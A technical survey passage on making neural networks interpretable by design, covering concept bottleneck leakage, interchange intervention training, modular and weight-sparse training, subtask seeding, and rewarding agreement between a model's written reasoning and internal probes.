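Joint training allows leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself. One of their examples has two concepts, and the answer is "yes" if either is present. Suppose the model gives the first concept a value of 0.9 when it is present. When it is absent, the value is 0.4 if the second concept is present and 0.1 if it isn't. These values are always correct when rounded to 0 or 1. But the second network can get the answer from this value alone, by outputting "yes" whenever it is above 0.25.

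Correcting a concept's value can then make the answer wrong. If only the second concept is present, the model gives the first a value of 0.4. Changing that to the true value, 0, changes the answer from the correct "yes" to "no". A leaky value also can't be read as the probability that the concept is present, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage by comparing how much the predicted value $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ each reveal about the answer $y$:

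$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty in the answer, and $I$ is the amount of that uncertainty removed by knowing the value. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true first concept removes 0.31 bits and knowing the leaky value removes all 0.81, so the score is 0.62.

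Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy didn't fall, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The only difference in training was that the concepts were given a tenth as much weight for the second model.

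### Why concept labels don't prevent leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the loss, which rewards each unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, one unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly.

They add a term that penalises the distance between a unit's value and a fixed target for its concept. In their experiments, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Two different values for "absent", like 0.1 and 0.4 in the example, can't both match the target, so the term penalises hiding information in the difference between them.

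Parisini and colleagues found that leakage gets worse when the concepts are weakly supervised, or when a concept's representation has more room than it needs, such as an unrestricted number for something that is only present or absent. Leakage also increased when the second network was too simple. Suppose the concepts in the arithmetic task are the sum and c, and the second network can only add weighted inputs. It can't multiply 5 by 4, so training can push the first network to encode the product in the value for the sum. Stronger supervision of the concepts generally didn't make up for an overly simple second network.

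The remaining cause of leakage is a missing concept. If the list leaves out something the answer depends on, a model can do better by encoding that information in the concepts it has. In 14 of 15 comparisons, removing concepts increased leakage.

A strict bottleneck prevents leakage by training the two networks independently and rounding each concept to 0 or 1. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) also keeps the two stages independent, but uses text instead of a fixed list of concepts. A frozen multimodal model writes captions for the image, and a classifier predicts the answer from them. The models of Viteri and colleagues similarly answer from their written steps alone, but in *Caption Bottleneck Models* the model that writes the text isn't trained to improve the answer.

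### Leakage that may be worth having

Strict bottlenecks can reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) trained models to recognise 200 bird species with only 22 named concepts. A strict model got 47.6% right. A model with 500 extra unnamed units got 73.3% right and predicted the concepts about equally well.

Correcting the concepts worked well in this second model because its training included an extra loss for errors in the answer when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. Its final layer also used the concepts much as the strict model's did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most important inputs for a given species, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

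Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage is benign, and that the same partial explanation is worth more from an accurate model than from an inaccurate one. That seems right for someone who wants useful predictions and some control over them. But about 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed units, which let the network bypass the human steps. A person who knows all 22 concepts therefore still can't follow much of what decides the answer.

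Even the claim about control has limits. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person will usually correct only a few concepts. A network may have learned to combine a wrong concept with unnamed information that compensates for it. Correcting only the concept then gives the second network a combination that did not occur in its training.

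Verghese and colleagues trained models on birds with 50 named concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting every concept improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced that share to 51.4%.

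The problem was smaller than these percentages make it look. At the worst point along the way, the loss rose by only 0.0054 on average, and by 0.0004 after the new training. Accuracy stayed near 78% throughout. Still, when a person corrects one concept and the answer changes, they can't be sure the correction changed it in the way the concept's name suggests.

### Named concepts in a language model

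Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built more than 33,000 named concepts, such as ones for content and tone, into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Models produced the concepts and labelled the training text with them. People then checked a sample, rating how well each name fitted words typical of its concept. They gave the model-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

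The concepts come after all the transformer layers, just before the model chooses a token. A module splits the final hidden state $h$ into three parts,

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is the same for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left. Because the last layer is linear, the score of each possible token is exactly the sum of three contributions, and a person can see how much a named concept added. The model performs within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

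The three parts always add up to the hidden state the transformer already computed, so the split doesn't change what the model writes unless someone edits a concept. Training encourages the model to use the concepts by randomly dropping the leftover part, so that the model can't rely on it. A company announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to each token. That figure covers both named and unnamed concepts, however, so the named share could be much smaller.

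This design makes the last stage of the computation easier to read and edit, but it reveals little about the steps before it. If the model answers "2" to the arithmetic question, the concepts might show that the text is about arithmetic, but not whether an earlier layer computed 43. To test that, a researcher would need the same tools as for any other transformer.

### Asking for the answer at every internal step

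Labels on internal steps can also do harm. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a small network that runs one transformer layer repeatedly to determine whether a path leads from one given point to another in a set of points joined by one-way links. Attention reaches only linked points, so information travels at most one link per run and needs at least five runs to cross a five-link path.

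The network was trained with a loss on only the final run, and no label described any step. Its accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect as soon as it had one run for each link in the path. This held for paths of up to eight links, though it had trained on paths of at most five. The network therefore takes the steps a person would expect, at least in how far it has searched, and it does so because of the restriction on attention.

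Chen then added a loss on the earlier runs. With $T$ runs, $\hat y^{(t)}$ for the answer read out after run $t$, and $\ell$ for the usual loss on an answer, the total is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\hat y^{(T)}, y) + \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\hat y^{(t)}, y)$$

so $\alpha = 0$ grades only the final run and $\alpha = 1$ grades every run equally.

| Runs graded | 12-link questions after one run | 10-link questions with enough runs | Training accuracy, averaged over runs |
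|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 50.0% | 84% | 87.6% |
| Mostly the final run ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 69.4% | 50% | 94.1% |
| Every run equally | 65.4% | 51% | 96.9% |

One run is too few for a network to work out whether a 12-link path exists, so without other clues it should be right about half the time. The networks that Chen graded at every run were right 65% to 70% of the time, probably because they had learned to use clues such as how many links leave the starting point. This raised their training accuracy, but they could no longer solve ten-link paths, even with enough runs.

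The harm appeared only in wider networks, with hidden states of at least 256 numbers. At a width of 128, no version got past eight links. As Chen increased the width to 384, average accuracy on paths longer than those in training rose from 75% to 87% with a loss on the final run alone, but stayed at about 75% with a loss on every run. The extra capacity seems to have improved the guesses instead of lengthening the search.

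Chen tested only one task, on a network with fewer than a million parameters. More importantly, the label at every run was the final answer rather than the result of a subtask, even at runs where the network couldn't have computed that answer yet. A label that matched the search would indicate, after run $t$, whether the end point is reachable within $t$ links. Chen didn't test such labels, so the result is not evidence against supervising a network on human intermediate results.

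### Choosing labels and limiting inputs

In the arithmetic task, suppose a developer builds an adder that receives a and b, and a multiplier that receives the adder's output and c. The adder can always match its label if the label is the sum, but not if it is the final digit, which also depends on c. When all digits are equally likely, any sum ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 makes every final digit equally likely. The final-digit label therefore doesn't train the adder to distinguish these sums, even though the multiplier must receive different outputs for them to compute the correct final digit. The parity labels that Wies and colleagues used avoid this problem because each one depends on only two earlier values.

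Even with a good label, a part can do other parts' work if it receives inputs it doesn't need. If the adder also receives c, it could output 7.08 for the inputs 5, 2 and 4. This rounds to the right sum, 7, but also contains the final answer, 8. Removing c from the adder's input prevents that. The adder could still output 7.052 to pass on the 5 and the 2 separately, so the developer should also round its output to a whole number.

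The multiplier needs limits too, because the adder's output won't matter if the multiplier can get a and b directly. The flexible counter had this problem because it could see the picture. But the multiplier must still be able to multiply, or training will push the adder to do some of the multiplication.

With these limits and an accurate adder, the swap test has to succeed for any multiplier that multiplies correctly, and no bypass is possible. However, the developer has to know the right decomposition in advance and obtain labels for it. This is simple for adding and multiplying, but a model that recognised birds from 22 concepts lost 26 points of accuracy, and nobody has a complete list of the intermediate results for most of what a language model does.

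## Training hidden states and weights toward a chosen structure

A developer can also keep an ordinary architecture and change the training. The usual losses for written steps don't specify what hidden computation the model should use. Several methods constrain that computation by adding a loss term for hidden states or weights, restricting the weights directly, or starting from a network that already performs a subtask.

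### Training a network to pass the swap test

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training, which turns the swap test into a loss. The developer writes the human steps as a program and chooses a location $L$ in the network to hold the sum. For each update, the software copies the state at $L$ from a source run on $x' = (a', b', c')$ into a base run on $x = (a, b, c)$. It then trains the network to give the answer that the program gives after the same swap. For the arithmetic task, the added loss is

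$$\text{loss}_{\text{swap}} = -\sum_{x,\,x'} \log p_{L \leftarrow x'}\big((a' + b') \cdot c \bmod 10 \mid x\big)$$

With the earlier base of 2, 3, 4 and source of 5, 2, 3, the program outputs 8. A network that bypasses $L$ might still give 0 a probability of 90%, 8 a probability of 2% and every other digit 1%, for a loss of −log 0.02, or 3.9. The gradient on each digit's score is its probability minus its target probability, so it is 0.90 for 0 and −0.98 for 8. A step of size 1 on the scores alone would raise the probability of 8 to 11% and lower that of 0 to 73%.

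Training uses the error to change the weights in three places. The layers above $L$ learn to combine whatever $L$ holds with the 4 from the base run. The layers below $L$ learn to put something there that reflects both the 5 and the 2 from the source run. Training also weakens the connections that carried 2 and 3 around $L$ in the base run, because they helped to produce the wrong answer. The training labels don't include the sum, 7, so the network can store it in any code that the later layers can multiply.

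If this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network passes the swap test on all of them. Neither result shows that the network has added the numbers by $L$, though, because a network that holds 5 and 2 separately at $L$ and adds them in a later layer also has zero loss and passes the test.

The paper's main vision experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in the training pictures, but they did in the test pictures.

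| Training | Right answers on test pictures | Interchange accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 20.6% |
| Answers, plus digit labels on hidden states | 0% | 20.5% |
| Answers, plus pictures with exchanged quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swap loss, same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swap loss, also between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swap loss between positions, plus digit labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |

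The digit labels are the closest thing here to ordinary supervision of intermediate results. They were used to train the network to make each digit decodable from the hidden state for its quadrant, but they had no effect on either score without the swap loss. The swap loss worked only when the software also copied hidden states from one position to another, which probably helped because it put digits in positions where they had been missing. Exchanging parts of the pictures does much the same thing to the input, and it achieved most of the gain.

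The two approaches differ more clearly on a language task. A BERT model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the relation between two matching phrases as the intermediate result. Training on extra sentences with exchanged phrases gave nearly perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. With the swap loss at layer 6 or later, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100%. Results were worse at earlier layers, so the developer has to choose a suitable location as well as the right program.

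The swap loss helped less on a third task, following commands in a grid world. On commands that needed longer move sequences than those in training, it raised accuracy from 6% to 10%, or to 26% when combined with labels.

### Computation outside the chosen locations

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found a more serious gap in interchange training, which swaps only the locations the developer has matched to the program. Other parts of the network can still affect the answer. Suppose one unmatched part adds some value to the result and another subtracts the same value. Both always run on the base input, so they cancel in every swap and never affect the loss.

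Their stricter version also swaps the unmatched parts, one at a time, and trains the network to keep its original answer. If $U$ is an unmatched part and $y$ is the right answer to the base input, the extra loss is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{strict}} = -\sum_{x,\,x'} \log p_{U \leftarrow x'}(y \mid x)$$

Swapping only the part that adds a now changes the answer, so training removes that part. On the arithmetic task, the developer would also have to assign a location to c. Otherwise, copying c from another run would correctly change the answer, but this loss would penalize the change and train the network to ignore c.

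Gupta and colleagues used the method to make transformers with known circuits for testing tools that find circuits. They took most of the circuits from short RASP programs and assigned each step to particular attention heads and feedforward networks. In networks trained without the strict loss, some components outside the intended circuit had large effects on the output. The 16 main networks, which were trained with it, passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs. Their weights also looked much more like those of ordinary networks than the weights of transformers compiled directly from the programs did, so a network can follow a known human program even if its weights don't look tidy.

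Each of these networks does one small task, and training usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU. The collection grew to 86 networks, but the method doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs and succeeded with eight. In 21 cases the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. These 30 programs may have been harder than average, since Gupta and colleagues had already trained networks on 59 others from the same source.

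Researchers have also used interchange training beyond toy programs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used it to predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes, and reports that different ways of matching the program to the network can give different results. The software library *pyvene* (2024) can apply the loss to a layer of GPT-2, but this doesn't show that a language model can learn a long program this way.

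The best evidence from language models concerns a much simpler target. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B, to report their own internal values, such as the activation of one neuron at one word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports matched the natural values well. But when the researchers replaced the value during the run, reports about neurons in late layers were no better than chance unless the word was near the end of the text. The models had learned to predict the value from other information in the text.

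The researchers then trained on natural and replaced values together:

$$\text{loss} = w\,\text{loss}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\text{loss}_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

The last term keeps the model's ordinary text predictions close to the original. This removed most of the bypass and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to new word positions but not to neurons or layers absent from training. If interchange training on a large model has the same limit, a developer would need to train with swaps for every subtask, because success on addition would give no assurance about multiplication.

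### Penalties for connections between groups

A developer who doesn't know the right program can still train for separateness. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into groups and measure how much of the matrix connects matching groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

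If a small matrix has weights of 3 and 2 within groups and two weights of 1 between groups, $C$ is 13/15, or 0.87. Reducing both between-group weights to 0.1 raises $C$ to 0.998. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 40 in their reported experiments.

Ordinary training produced little separation of this kind. When a clustering method split a layer of an image classifier into the two best groups it could find, $C$ was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. With the new loss, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while every matrix became fully separable. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could raise $C$ without hurting performance, but only up to a limit that varied by layer. The limit was usually higher for matrices leading into the feedforward networks than for those leading out.

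The groups are arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons. The researchers tried using the network's gradients to choose them but found no lasting benefit. Training determines what each block does, and nothing ties a block to a human subtask. In the image classifier, the blocks specialised in different labels, such as particular kinds of object. An arithmetic network could similarly use one block for even answers and another for odd ones. Removing a block would have a clear, selective effect, but neither block would be specifically for addition.

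The penalty also applies only to the matrices the developer includes. For the language model, the researchers trained separateness into feedforward matrices, so attention can still mix information from different blocks. Because a high $C$ describes only one set of weights, a researcher still needs the removal test to find out whether the whole network keeps two functions separate.

### Penalties for long connections

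Brain-inspired modular training, introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), doesn't fix the groups in advance. It gives every neuron a position in space and charges each connection for its length as well as its strength:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,\lvert w_{ij} \rvert$$

A weight of 2 adds 6 to the penalty if it connects neurons three units apart, and 2 if they are one unit apart. Gradient descent can shrink the weights on long connections but can't move neurons, so the software also occasionally swaps two neurons when that shortens their connections. Neurons that work together tend to end up close together, and in small networks a person can see the resulting modules in a diagram.

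Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether brain-inspired modular training makes circuits easier to find automatically. He trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, then looked for the neurons that detect closed circles by copying activations from pictures of an 8 into runs on a 3. Nainani reports that the search was faster and found better, sparser circuits than it did in networks trained with no penalty or with only part of the method.

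Nainani chose circles on the assumption that a good digit classifier would have a circuit for them. But an 8 also differs from a 3 in other ways, such as the amount of ink on the left, so neurons that turn one answer into the other don't necessarily detect circles. The training did nothing to encourage a circle detector. Like the penalty on groups, the method makes whatever parts the network has easier to see. It has also been shown mostly on toy problems, where the networks are small enough to diagram every neuron on one page.

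### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and removed most of the connections. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

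For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text about equally well.

The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes (neurons or individual channels between components) and nine connections. An early layer computes two values at each opening mark: whether it is a quotation mark, and whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A person would probably describe the task the same way.

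On another task, deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model's method was legible but different from a person's. A person would count the brackets still open, but the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few, and it did. Lengthening the list also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

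This result comes closer to legibility than most from networks trained on human steps, because the researchers correctly predicted an unusual failure. Nobody had given the model a decomposition of either task.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Increasing the total size improves both ability and legibility, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing legibility. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took a researcher about a day of work. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

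They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, using learned maps, called bridges, to translate between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit for the colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. If this approach scales, a developer could study a dense model through a sparse counterpart, but the evidence so far is two simple edits to a four-layer model.

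### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Searching for the smallest circuit can be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model should continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The model had no reason to learn this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. For comparison, a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes.

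In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her". All the sentences used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by outputting the pronoun for the gender opposite to Alex's. Drori repeated the search 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs found an accurate enough circuit. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on a rule that the model wasn't using.

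Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. His results may also overstate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because he set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, and he suspects that using averages would have produced larger but more faithful circuits. Circuit size alone is still a poor measure of legibility. The bracket circuit is more convincing because predictions based on it held in the full model.

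*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the search by examining single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Starting from a network that does a subtask

Another approach puts the structure in at the beginning. A developer trains a small network on a subtask, copies it into a larger network, and trains the larger one on the full task. The developer hopes that training will build on the part that already works.

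An informal experiment tried this with Domineering, a game in which one player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally. A small transformer learned to judge positions and, as a subtask, to give the difference between the number of vertical and horizontal moves available in each of 16 areas of the board. Its weights then became part of the first three layers of a larger transformer. The new components in those layers started with output weights of zero, so at first the layers computed exactly what the small network had. The larger network then trained only on the game.

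The network seeded with a small one that had learned the subtask trained faster than a randomly initialized network, as expected given its extra training. At the end of training, a linear probe on its third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the move differences, compared with 28% for the randomly initialized network. A network seeded with a small one that had never learned the subtask scored lower than both, so learning the subtask itself seems to have had a lasting effect on the network.

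The trace was faint compared with that in the small network, where a probe could easily read the same information. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped, and the data fit both a curve where it disappears and one where a little remains. The experiment had only three runs per condition, and without a swap test it can't show whether the larger network used the information. It gives some support to Ought's expectation that training for results gradually removes a meaningful decomposition.

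### Training the text to agree with a probe

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing steps that agree with what a probe detects inside the models. The methods above instead change a network's internals to fit a structure.

For each response, the probe judges whether the model internally used a given strategy, and a separate check judges whether the written steps claim that it did. The reward is

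$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{text and probe agree}]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. It is neutral about the strategy itself. A model can earn the second part by using the human steps and writing them, or by doing neither.

The researchers tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions with two lookups, questions with a misleading hint, and two-digit multiplication. Before this training, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on agreement, where 1 is perfect. The best of three training methods raised the score by 0.12 to 0.24 on the lookups, 0.09 to 0.16 on the hints, and 0.09 to 0.11 on the multiplication. Accuracy barely fell overall, and it improved on multiplication. Agreement also rose when the researchers measured it with tools not used in the training.

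On the lookups and hints, training mainly changed the text. In Qwen3-8B, the largest shift on the lookups affected 21% of the questions. Before training, the model named the expected intermediate person or thing on these questions even though the probe couldn't find it inside the model. After training, it no longer named it, so its text described its computation more accurately and was less like the human decomposition.

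Multiplication showed the opposite. The models had to write two partial products and add them, and the probe was meant to detect whether the total came from those written numbers or from direct recall. Among the problems where agreement improved, changing a partial product affected the result 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. The researchers selected these problems because they had improved, so the change across all problems was smaller. Training still changed how the models compute, by making them rely more on the text, which is offloading. The result doesn't show how they add the two numbers in a single pass.

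The usefulness of the reward depends on how accurate the probe is. On the hint questions, a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's short answers scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the same probe scored 0.775 when the model wrote a long chain of reasoning first. Retraining the probe on long reasoning raised its score to 0.894. Training Qwen3-8B with the new probe then raised agreement by only 0.04 to 0.05 when the researchers counted the whole chain. A developer who keeps an old probe after changing how a model reasons would be rewarding agreement with less reliable readings.

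### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Whether the structure is the human one | Largest networks tested | How a network can satisfy the measure and compute elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange training | Yes, the developer writes the program | BERT; about 1 to 2 billion parameters for reports on single values | Add after the chosen location, or use unmatched parts that cancel out |
| Strict interchange training | Yes | Small transformers that do one task | Add after the chosen location, or behave differently on unfamiliar inputs |
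| Penalty on links between groups | No | GPT-2 small | Split cases instead of subtasks, or mix the groups through other matrices |
| Penalty on long connections | No | Small networks | Carry information a long way through several short connections |
| Weight sparsity | Only if the network happens to find it | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | It can't avoid the zeros, but the circuit a search finds may not be the one it uses |
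| Seeding with a subtask network | At the start | A small game-playing transformer | Ignore or overwrite the seeded part, since later training doesn't measure it |
| Agreement between text and probe | Only if the model already uses it or learns to | 9 billion parameters | Hold a state that the probe recognises but later layers don't use |

The method that worked on the largest models for a whole task doesn't prescribe a strategy, while the method that enforces a full human program most strictly has worked only on networks built for a single small task. For a short program with known intermediate results, strict interchange training is probably the best choice. If a developer mainly wants to predict a small model's behavior and doesn't mind how it works, weight sparsity has the better record.

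Sparsity and interchange training could also complement each other. A sparse network has fewer connections that can bypass the chosen location, and interchange training could teach it the human program, which sparsity alone doesn't provide. None of the experiments here combined the two.

Training a network on any of these measures makes that measure weaker evidence. A network trained to pass swaps at one location will pass them there, and a model with few connections can be expected to have a small circuit. The developer should therefore keep some tests, such as those for separate parts and reuse, out of training.
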